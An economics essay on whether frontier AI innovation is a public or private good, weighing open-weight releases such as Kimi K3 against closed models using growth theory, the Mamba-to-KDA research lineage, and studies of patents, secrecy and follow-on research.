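# Open or closed frontier AI: is innovation a public good or a private one?

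## What is shared, what is withheld, and what makes something a public good

A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. Each company has to decide how much of what it learns to give away. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The developer of an open-weight model releases its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. The choice raises an older question in economics about whether new ideas do the most good when everyone can use them, or whether nobody will pay to find them unless the finder can keep them.

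In July 2026 the question became a political dispute. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched the model Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that, on Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat all but the strongest American models. US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes a letter opposing restrictions from more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Ten days earlier, China's president, Xi (2026), had told a Shanghai conference in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable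 System* that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI".

### Rivalry and excludability

"Public good" has a narrower meaning in economics than "good for the public". Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a founding paper of modern growth theory, gives the two definitions it rests on. A good is rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and nonrival if one person's use in no way limits another's. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

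| | Owner can keep non-payers out | Owner cannot, or only at too high a cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rival** | Private good: a sandwich, a haircut | Common resource: fish in the open sea, a space in a shopping-centre car park |
| **Nonrival** | Club good: an encrypted television channel, a copy-protected computer program | Public good: street lighting, the published results of basic research |

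The car park, the program and basic research are Romer's examples. The car park is non-excludable because a barrier and an attendant would cost more than the space is worth, so excludability depends partly on the cost of keeping people out. It also depends on law and the owner's decisions, whereas rivalry depends only on the nature of the thing. K3's weights moved from the left column to the right when Moonshot posted them, although the numbers were the same on 26 July and 27 July.

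By this test the two speakers meant different things. Amodei's reason was that such models "don't cost anything besides the compute [processing power] needed to run them", which is close to the textbook sense. Xi used the phrase more loosely. In the same speech he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars. A place on a course is rival, because only one student can fill it, and excludable, because the organiser chooses who gets it.

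Romer thought private firms could not supply public goods, since nobody has to pay for them. But Moonshot supplied something very like a public good, for reasons related to what else it sells.

### Arrow's dilemma

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why markets handle ideas badly. He treated invention as the production of information, which often costs almost nothing to pass on. If one more user costs nothing, any price above zero shuts out somebody who would have benefited, so the efficient price of an existing idea is zero. But at that price the inventor earns nothing, and firms that expect to earn nothing don't pay for research.

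To illustrate the dilemma with invented numbers, suppose a method costs $120 million to find. Five firms would each gain $40 million from it, and another five would each gain $10 million. The total gain would be $250 million, so the research is worth doing.

- At a price of $40 million, five firms buy. The inventor makes a profit of $80 million. The other five go without, and society forgoes $50 million of value while saving nothing.
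- At $10 million all ten buy, but revenue is only $100 million and the inventor loses $20 million.
- At zero all ten would use the method, except that no firm would have spent the $120 million to find it.

The inventor could avoid this problem by charging each firm what the method is worth to it. That would require knowing all ten firms' private valuations and stopping firms that paid a low price from reselling the method.

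Arrow doubted that inventors could reliably charge even a single price. Any buyer can reproduce the information and undercut the seller. A buyer also cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no reason to pay. Using an idea in a product reveals some of it, and employees take more of it to their next jobs. Patents help only partly. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat. A patent might cover uses of that metal, but another inventor who then tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and no workable law could make him pay for it.

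A firm can avoid the problem of selling an idea by keeping it secret and using it only in its own business. Arrow counted this as a kind of property too, and closed AI developers treat most of their training methods this way. The drawback is that another firm might be able to do more with the idea.

He concluded that private firms will do too little research, and that the world will make too little use of whatever they keep exclusive. He wanted governments or other bodies not guided by profit and loss to make up the shortfall.

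Arrow showed that a monopolist has less incentive to invent than an outsider who can license to a competitive industry, so the dilemma is not an argument for letting one firm dominate. Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making each unit of a product. If the saving is large enough, an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can collect the full monopoly profit P′ in royalties. A firm that already monopolises the product was earning P before the invention, so it gains only P′ − P by inventing. Arrow proved that the monopolist's incentive is also weaker when the saving is small. The comparison assumes that the inventor can collect royalties, and Arrow granted that a monopolist may be better able to capture an idea's value. By monopoly, he also meant a market with barriers to entry. He considered a firm with a temporary lead, which newcomers can overtake with their own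 innovations, closer to competition. Whether a leading AI developer fits the first description or the second depends on how long leads last.

### Basic research and partly excludable ideas

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results serve only as an input to further research. Richard Nelson had made this case in 1959, arguing that nobody can predict which inventions a basic finding will make possible, and that the firm that paid for the finding may have no use for them. A company with many lines of business is more likely to use them, but even it captures only part of the value. Nelson advised keeping such findings in the public domain.

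Nelson still thought so nearly fifty years later, but in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) he retracted one assumption, that nobody could legally patent basic science. He describes a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells by a particular molecule on their surface. The patent also covered any other antibody that recognises the same molecule, so its holder in effect owned the molecule. The usual analysis of patents assumes a finished product and weighs higher prices for buyers against stronger incentives for inventors. Nelson argued that when researchers need the patented thing for their own work, its owner can decide who gets to work on the next advance, and the patent may slow progress. He placed computer science among the fields where research seeks deep understanding and practical results at once. A better way to train an AI model fits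 that description because it improves this year's product and is also the starting point for next year's research.

Romer put these observations into a theory of growth. He argues that technology is nonrival and *partly* excludable, which makes it neither a conventional good nor a public good. It must be partly excludable because firms invest in it on purpose, which they would do only if they expected to keep some of the gain.

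The mathematics is short. Let output be F(A, X), where A stands for designs and other nonrival inputs and X for rival ones such as factories and workers. A firm that wants to double its output can build a second factory and hire a second workforce. It doesn't need a second design, since both factories can use the first. So for any multiple λ greater than one,

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), and therefore F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

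Romer's example is a disk-drive maker that uses 10,000 hours of engineering to design a 20-megabyte drive and builds 100,000 drives a year. Doubling the factory and workforce gives 200,000 drives. If the firm had also doubled the design hours and developed a 30-megabyte drive, it would be making three times the original storage with twice the inputs. But if competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, revenue covers wages and the interest on the factory and leaves nothing for the engineers who designed the drive. A firm that pays for design therefore has to charge more than the cost of production, which it can do only if it can exclude copiers to some degree.

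Romer also distinguished designs from skills. Once a design exists, copying it costs almost nothing. A skill such as addition is rival, even though it consists entirely of knowledge, because a person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first.

### The layers of AI knowledge

A frontier model draws on several kinds of knowledge and equipment, and they fall in different cells of the table above.

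| Layer | Rival? | How a holder can exclude others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published methods | No | Hardly at all after publication, except by patent |
| Unpublished know-how | Written notes and code are nonrival; a researcher's skill is rival | Secrecy, contracts, paying staff enough to stay |
| Training data | No | Secrecy, licences, copyright |
| Weights | No | Keeping them on private servers; after release, only licence terms |
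| Access through a service | Yes, once the service is full | Accounts, fees, limits on use, blocked regions |
| Compute | Yes | Ownership, price, export controls |

Know-how leaks in the ways Arrow described, through staff who leave and through the product itself. A model offered as a service also leaks, because customers see its outputs and a competitor can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Compute hardly leaks, since a chip can only be in one data centre at a time. That is one reason governments that want to hold back a rival often restrict its access to chips.

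A model that is free to copy can still be expensive to use. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. That takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and the thousandth copy costs no more than the second. Running the model, however, requires chips that hold the weights in memory and do arithmetic with them for every fragment of text produced for every user. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone would fill twenty of them, and any set of chips can serve only so many requests at once. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies serve K3 too, but they had to supply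 the chips.

In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reports on a survey of 1,411 developers. The difficulty they named most often was infrastructure and compute costs, at 27%, just ahead of security, privacy and compliance at 26%.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) sorts AI models by which of three components outsiders can get: training data, weights and code. A closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, comes with none of them. An open-weight release includes the weights, so users can run the model privately and train it further, but they cannot find out what went into it. An open-source release must also include the training code and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer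 built the dataset.

The extra components are mostly useful for studying the model. The research institute Ai2 releases every component of its Olmo models. Researchers added new information to one Olmo model's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it, which nobody could do with the weights alone.

Very few well-known models go this far. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for. (That requirement comes from the Initiative's definition for AI, although the ten criteria Mozilla prints beside the finding come from its older definition for software.) The finding covers only prominent models. Olmo qualifies, and Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Still, when a politician or a newspaper calls a leading Chinese model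 "open source", the accurate term is nearly always "open-weight".

Licences are another form of exclusion, even for weights that anyone can download. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo, compares them in his lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses a standard permissive licence that lets people modify and resell its models. K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. K3 is therefore about as close to a public good as software gets for a student or a hospital, while a large cloud company has to negotiate to sell access to it. It is uncertain how enforceable such terms are, since courts have yet to test many of them.

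### Publicness by degrees

Given these partial cases, it makes sense to ask how public a model is instead of whether it is public. Zhang and Zhang (2026) try to measure this in *Beyond Private or Public*. They call language models "quasi-public goods" and score each model from 0 to 1 on non-rivalry, non-excludability, and net externalities (the benefits to outsiders minus the harms). Their index is the unweighted average of the three scores. The data come from 2022 to 2024, so the scores describe models that are now old.

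| Model | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net externalities | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama (Meta, open-weight) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen (Alibaba, open-weight) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude (Anthropic, closed) | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini (Google, closed) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, closed) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

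The non-rivalry scores in the first column are odd, because Qwen scores 0.30 and the closed Claude scores 0.98, even though anyone could copy Qwen's weights without leaving fewer for others. Zhang and Zhang measure capacity against the number of users, which gives some information about how crowded a service is but very little about weights. They also credit Llama's first place to its externalities, although their own figures give Qwen the higher externalities score and show Llama ahead because of non-rivalry. Averaging only the other two columns puts Qwen first at 0.80 and Llama second at 0.65, with the three closed models between 0.31 and 0.34. The ranking of individual models is therefore fragile, but the gap between open-weight and closed models widens when non-rivalry is excluded.

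Zhang and Zhang also follow one company over time. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to itself, and its index falls from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.60 for GPT-3 and 0.37 for GPT-4. Crowding again explains part of the fall, but the steepest drop is in non-excludability, from 0.85 to 0.25, which was OpenAI's decision. Training costs rose over the same period, from $50,000 for GPT-2 to $100 million for GPT-4, according to the rough industry estimates that Zhang and Zhang use. Three models from one company can't show that rising cost caused the closure, but Arrow's dilemma would lead us to expect this pattern, because a company stands to lose more by giving away an idea that cost more to find.

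### Should it be shared, and can it be kept?

People who argue about openness often don't distinguish what developers *should* share from what will *stay* secret whatever anyone wants. For example, someone may believe that a company should keep its training methods private, because it has to recover what it spent on them, and still expect every rival to have them within a year. Someone else may want everything published but expect the best laboratory to stay ahead, because its researchers' skill takes years to teach and rivals can't use its chips while it is using them.

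Different evidence bears on whether to share and on whether secrets last. The first depends on how much exclusivity funds research and limits use, and for some models on how much harm a free copy could do. The second depends on how fast staff and ideas move, and on how much a rival can reconstruct from a finished product. Amodei's post touches on both. On what should be allowed, he argues against a ban on open-weight models and for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also asks for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would be unnecessary if a company could sell access to a closed model without letting out some of its knowledge.

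## The case for sharing: new ideas are built from published ones

Arrow's dilemma covers the loss to firms that have to go without an idea. People who favour openness argue that society also loses everything those firms would have invented with it, and that this loss is larger. Economists call innovation cumulative when each new product depends on several earlier steps of research. In a cumulative field, keeping an idea secret can prevent every later idea that needed it.

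Publishing a method also lets groups with different ideas about what is promising search for ways to build on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method has one valuable follow-up, and that any research group has a 10% chance of spotting it within a year. A company that keeps the method to itself has a 10% chance. If it publishes and twenty groups look independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The company could hire twenty teams of its own, but teams that answer to the same managers tend to share a view of what is promising, and if all twenty look in the same place, the chance drops back to 10%.

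The owner of an idea can let others build on it for a fee, and society loses nothing if they reach a deal, but *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) explains why such deals often fail. Suppose a drug company wants to develop a diagnostic test from a gene that another firm controls. The test, again with invented figures, would cost $60 million to develop and earn $100 million. If the firms negotiate before the work starts, both can gain by dividing the $40 million profit. If they negotiate afterwards, the drug company has already spent its $60 million, and the gene's owner can hold out for half of the $100 million. The drug company would then lose $10 million, so if it foresees this, it won't develop the test.

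Licensing agreements made before the research would solve the problem, but the owner often doesn't know what the research will cost, and talks can break down over the price. Williams cites evidence that only 23% of licensing agreements in chemicals and pharmaceuticals came before the research. With a secret training method, the talks may not begin at all, because outsiders don't know there is anything to license.

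### From Mamba to Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3 is a well-documented example of cumulative innovation, since the people at each step published what they did.

Most language models are transformers. As a transformer reads, it keeps a record of every token (a word or part of a word) and compares each new token with the whole record, a process called attention. Attention works well, but doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The alternative is a memory of fixed size, which takes less computation but requires the model to select what to keep.

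The older state space models that Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton worked on had a fixed-size memory and updated it by the same rule for every token, so they couldn't retain a name while ignoring the filler around it. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made the rule depend on the current token. This ruled out the mathematical shortcut that had made these models fast to train, so they also wrote an algorithm suited to how graphics chips move data between fast and slow memory. Their model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. They posted the code and the weights.

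Their next version, Mamba2, is closely related to another line of research called linear attention, and the later steps are easiest to follow in that form. The memory is a grid of numbers, S. Each token supplies a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under it. To look something up, the model multiplies S by a vector of the same kind as the keys. The designs differ in how they update S with each new token.

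| Design | New memory | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ | Adds each value and never removes any |
| Mamba2 | αS + vkᵀ | Fades the whole memory by a factor α, then adds |
| DeltaNet | S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ | Replaces what was stored under this key |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ | Fades the whole memory, then replaces |
| Kimi Delta Attention | SD + β(v − SDk)kᵀ | Fades each channel at its own rate (the diagonal matrix D), then replaces |

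Suppose the memory holds 5 under some key and a new token brings the value 8 for the same key. Linear attention adds them, so a later lookup returns 13. Mamba2 with α at one half returns 10.5. DeltaNet looks up the 5, adds the difference of 3, and returns 8 if β, the strength of the correction, is 1.

DeltaNet corrects only one entry in its memory at a time, so it is slow to clear out an old subject when the text moves to a new one. Mamba2 can clear its memory quickly, but it can't forget one thing without fading everything else. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined Mamba2's fading with DeltaNet's correction. They tested models with 1.3 billion weights on finding a long random identifier in a text of about 2,000 tokens. DeltaNet succeeded 47.0% of the time, Mamba2 47.6%, and the combination, Gated DeltaNet, 84.2%. DeltaNet was better at finding a simple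 passkey in 8,000 tokens, scoring 98.8% to Gated DeltaNet's 91.8%.

DeltaNet dates from 2021 and its correction rule from 1960, but few people used DeltaNet because it was slow to train. In 2024 Songlin Yang and other researchers sped it up with a technique from 1985 for multiplying a certain kind of matrix. *Gated Delta Networks*, by Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, then extended the faster algorithm to include fading. Nelson thought nobody could predict this sort of use, and the mathematicians of 1985 could hardly have sold a licence for it.

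Moonshot took the next step in October 2025. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single fading factor with a separate one for each channel of the memory, so that a model can drop some kinds of information quickly and keep others. Yang had also already published per-channel fading, but for models without the correction rule. Moonshot called the result Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, and built a model of 48 billion weights that mixes it with full attention. The mix is three layers of KDA to one of full attention, according to *Kimi K3* (2026) by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The record that full attention keeps shrank by up to 75%, as expected if only a quarter of the layers still keep one. On texts of a million tokens, the model generated output up to six times as fast. Moonshot released the weights and the core code.

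Nine months later, Moonshot AI used KDA in K3, a model almost sixty times larger. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 improved scaling efficiency about 2.5 times over the previous model, K2, which means K2's methods would need roughly 2.5 times as much compute to get the same results. That figure covers all of K3's changes, including KDA; Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier ones; a sparser design that uses only 16 of 896 specialist sub-networks for each token; and better data and training recipes. SemiAnalysis gives a gain of 1.25 times for Attention Residuals. If the gains multiply, the other changes, including KDA, account for a factor of two, but KDA's share is unknown.

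Moonshot's KDA drew on a paper with two NVIDIA authors, and NVIDIA has since built on KDA. Its *Gated DeltaNet-2* has separate controls for how much to erase and how much to write, whereas KDA controls both with a single number, β. *Complex KDA* (2026) also extends KDA's design, with Swiss, German and EU funding and time on public supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Alibaba's latest Qwen models and Olmo Hybrid, which he worked on, use a related architecture. He credits academia with much of the progress.

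If Gu and Dao had kept Mamba secret, the world would probably have lost some time, but not the whole chain of work that followed. Yang and colleagues list several other designs whose memory fades in the same way as Mamba2's, including one from 2021, so somebody else would likely have supplied that part. Songlin Yang's name is on both *Gated Delta Networks* and *Kimi Linear*, which suggests that the idea reached Moonshot partly through a person who already understood it, as well as through publication. We can trace this chain only because the researchers published their work. OpenAI and Anthropic can read Moonshot's paper, and they may be using KDA or may have found something better, but Moonshot has no equivalent paper from them to read.

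### Genes, mice and Bell Labs

One chain of published ideas can't show how much research is lost to secrecy, because models that were never built can't be observed. Economists have instead looked for episodes in which some ideas became free to use while similar ones stayed restricted.

Williams studied the race to read the human genome. The public Human Genome Project posted each gene online within twenty-four hours of sequencing it. Celera, a private company, published a draft genome in 2001 but restricted use of the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use them free for non-commercial work. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and everyone knew that would happen by 2003.

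Celera held 1,682 of 27,882 genes in this way. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and 3% had led to a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. Those gaps exaggerate the effect, because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself before and after the restrictions ended, and compared the Celera genes freed in 2002 with those freed in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it was freed. Across these tests, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. Annual publications on the genes freed in 2003 caught up with those on the genes freed in 2002, but knowledge of their links to disease was still behind when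 the data ended in 2009, so the research lost during the extra year of restriction seems not to have been made up.

Celera relied on access fees and contract terms, much as closed AI developers do. The harm in AI might be smaller, because a laboratory that can't get one training method can often find another, while a gene has no substitute. But it could also be larger, because Celera let anyone look at its data, while closed developers don't let outsiders see their weights or most of their methods.

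The mouse study tests the argument about many searchers more directly. The chemical company DuPont held patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. Academics needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. Nothing changed for mice made by the more common knock-out method, so those mice could serve as a comparison.

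*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) tracked research on 2,171 engineered mice by recording who cited the article that first described each one. An earlier version of the study, cited by Williams, estimated that citations rose by 20 to 40% for the newly accessible mice. The new citations came mainly from researchers and institutions that had not worked with these mice before, and they linked the mice to new subjects (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016). A laboratory that already had a licence could carry on as before, but few laboratories would pay a large fee to test an unusual idea that might fail.

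The agreements didn't reduce the creation of new mice, although a simple theory of incentives predicts that they would. That's encouraging, but academics made many of those mice, and academics depend on grants and reputation. The study doesn't show whether DuPont would have paid for a third method after losing most of the income from the first two.

A larger case involved the Bell System, the US telephone monopoly. In 1956 the government settled an antitrust suit against Bell on condition that it license all its existing patents free of charge. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and the settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents in force. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17% over the first five years, compared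 with citations of similar patents from elsewhere. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, old companies by about 6%.

All of the increase came from outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a rival with free patents had almost nobody to sell to. Bell didn't control the customers in other industries, and newcomers flourished there. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the suit with allowing the independent American semiconductor industry to start. For AI, this suggests that open models will do the most good where new firms can also get chips and reach buyers, and much less where the company releasing the model controls access to both.

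The decree did reduce Bell's own follow-on work, though by less than it increased everyone else's. Unlike any AI company, Bell was a regulated monopoly, and regulators set its prices to give it a fair return on its investment. Watzinger and colleagues think this protection kept the loss small.

Not every study finds harm. In work published in 2019, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found that gene patents had no important effect on later research. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, using the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others. By contrast, Watzinger and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on innovation rises by 50% after a court strikes down a patent, although people tend to go to court over the patents that obstruct them most.

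The gene results may differ because patent applications are public. Researchers could read about a gene whether or not its patent was granted, and the patent affected only what they were allowed to do. Secrecy also stops researchers from learning about the work. Closed AI developers rely mainly on secrecy, so the null result gives some reassurance about patents on AI methods but little about unpublished methods. Publication can't be the whole explanation, because the mice and the Bell inventions were also patented, and freeing them did help. How owners use their rights also seems to matter. DuPont demanded annual reports and Bell refused licences to competitors, while the owners of many gene patents may never have enforced them.

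### The July letter

Many of the same arguments appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from companies opposing restrictions on open-weight models. Microsoft organised the letter, which is dated 24 July. Early reports listed about twenty signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later additions.

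The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for routine work. This follows from weights being nonrival, although users still pay for compute. The signatories also argue that when many organisations can run and adapt the same model, competition grows among cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies as well as model developers, and prices fall. The Bell study supports this where small firms can reach customers.

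Their claim about control is that a customer running a model on its own machines keeps its data, can't get locked in to one supplier, and owns any improvements it makes. The diagnostic-test problem arises here too. After a hospital has spent two years adapting a closed model, it can't recover what it spent, and the developer can raise the price or withdraw the model. With downloaded weights, the hospital can invest without that fear. Of the three claims, this one has the clearest link to innovation, because it concerns whether people will build on a model at all.

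The letter contains no figures, and its main evidence is the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. Most of its signatories have something to gain from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, which free models need as much as paid ones do. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models. Uber, DoorDash and Spotify buy AI and want it to be cheap. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise have to pay a frontier developer. Meta and Mistral have released open-weight models of their own. These interests don't make the letter's claims false, but they do mean that the number of signatures adds little support.

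OpenAI and Google signed too, although they keep their best models closed. The two positions are consistent because the letter doesn't ask any company to release anything. It asks the government not to restrict open models prematurely, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers. It also defends distillation and concedes that nobody can recall weights after release.

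The letter is about weights, but the work that led from Mamba to K3 relied mostly on papers and code. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh needed the equations behind Mamba2 and DeltaNet, and an efficient way to compute them. Weights help a company adapt a finished model, but designing a better one requires knowing how the last one works and what its developers tried that failed. The government could grant everything in the letter while developers became steadily more secretive about their methods.

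### Shut out of the frontier

Academics complain mainly about that secrecy and the cost of working at the frontier. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks (which signed the letter), makes the case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He argues that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but can now hardly get access to the systems that companies built on them. A new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, and the best researchers increasingly work for a few closed laboratories. Konwinski describes a policy that let Anthropic quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic withdrew it after researchers objected. He worries that a company in control of the frontier can decide which research others may do, which is close to what Nelson feared from patents on basic science.

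Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, writes that for people outside the big companies, "small innovations on small models have no relevance or impact" (quoted in Kelkar 2026, *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*). The history of KDA is evidence against this. Mamba was a small innovation on small models by two university researchers, and its descendants were in a frontier model within three years. But it took a company to test the idea at 2.8 trillion weights. Academics can still propose ideas that matter, but they depend on companies to try them at full scale and report the results.

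Recht calls open weights a good first step and wants researchers to pool people, data and compute as well. Konwinski similarly proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic funding and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to approaches those companies overlook.

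Kelkar warns that people who agree on openness may want different things from it. The free-software movement set out to give computer users control over their machines, but in his view it mainly gave developers more freedom. His history also shows that an owner with no use for an idea may share it casually. Bell Labs created the Unix operating system around 1970 and had no plans for it, so it licensed the system to universities for between $150 and $800. Programmers at many institutions then improved it. Bell gave up very little by sharing Unix because the 1956 decree had barred it from businesses outside telecommunications, whereas a company whose main product is its model would give up much more.

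### Paying for the next idea

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) studied a large panel of American firms to measure how much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. A firm's research helps firms that work on similar technology, which learn from it, but hurts firms that sell similar products, which lose customers. To separate the two effects, they measured how much firms overlapped in the fields where they held patents and in the industries where they made sales. They also used changes in tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. The learning effect was much larger, and they estimated that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that did it.

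Supporters of openness can point to this as proof that shared knowledge is valuable. It also shows that firms have too little incentive to do research, even with the patents and secrets they already have. More sharing could weaken that incentive further, as Arrow's dilemma implies.

None of the studies above rules this out, because each starts with an idea that somebody had already paid to develop. Williams notes that Celera may have entered the race only because it expected to control what it found. After it entered, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. If Celera's entry brought the whole genome forward by two years, that benefit could outweigh the research its restrictions prevented. Her results show only that, once Celera had done the work, it would have been better to reward the company another way, such as having a government buy its gene data and release it.

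Someone has to pay for that solution. Gu and Dao had university posts, and Yang did the work on *Gated Delta Networks* as an intern at Nvidia, which makes its money from chips. Universities and companies with interns can afford to fund papers like theirs. Training a frontier model costs far more, and the investors who pay for it expect to get their money back.

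## The case for exclusive control: someone has to pay for the frontier

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that investors in new technology got their money back through a temporary monopoly. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he imagined a manufacturer who brings power looms into a trade that still weaves by hand. The price of cloth has to cover the cost of hand weaving, so the owner of the looms, whose costs are lower, keeps the difference. Other manufacturers see the profit, buy looms of their own and undercut each other until it is gone. In Schumpeter's view, that profit was the entrepreneur's reward for innovating, and the public got cheap cloth when it ended.

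In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter defended some of the devices firms use to make their profits last longer. A firm that invests while technology is changing can't tell what its rivals will bring out next, so it may not invest at all without a patent, a secret process or a long contract signed in advance. Schumpeter compared these protections to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. He also thought a few very large prizes drew effort from many people who would end up with little or nothing.

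Arrow's proof that a secure monopolist has less incentive to invent is compatible with this, because Schumpeter's monopolist expects to lose its position. A company that nobody can catch may stop trying, but a company also needs a long enough lead to recover its costs. People who defend closed AI on economic grounds think that free models make that lead too short.

### How firms protect inventions

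Two large surveys asked American manufacturers how they keep the profit from their inventions. Richard Nelson, the economist of basic research, helped run both. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987) reports the Yale survey, in which Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate each method of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) reports the Carnegie Mellon survey, in which Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked 1,478 laboratories in 1994 what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected.

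| Method | Yale: products (1–7) | Yale: processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon: products | Carnegie Mellon: processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patents that prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.7 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing capability | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

Lead time, the head start a firm has before rivals copy it, ranked above patents in both surveys, for both new products and new production processes. Secrecy also ranked above patents for processes. The Yale managers still rated patents above secrecy for products, presumably because a rival can buy a product and take it apart, but by 1994 secrecy ranked higher for products too. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh found that firms often chose not to patent an invention because the patent would disclose it or because rivals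 could legally invent around it. Patents were most effective in drugs and medical equipment, where they still protected only about half of new products.

A training method is a process, and a developer that sells access to its model as a service keeps rivals from taking the product apart, although they can still learn from its outputs. So closed AI developers depend mainly on secrecy and lead time, as most of these manufacturers did.

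The surveys record managers' opinions, and they don't show how much research the firms would have done with less protection. Still, no method of protection worked for much more than half of innovations, and all these firms were paying for laboratories anyway. Firms can evidently keep doing research despite a good deal of copying, although a survey of laboratories leaves out any firm that gave up research because of copying.

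### Why OpenAI stopped publishing

OpenAI is a useful case because it started out promising to share its work, and many of its founders' emails are now public. In *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would share any patents with the world and whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". It said it could concentrate on doing good because it had no financial obligations.

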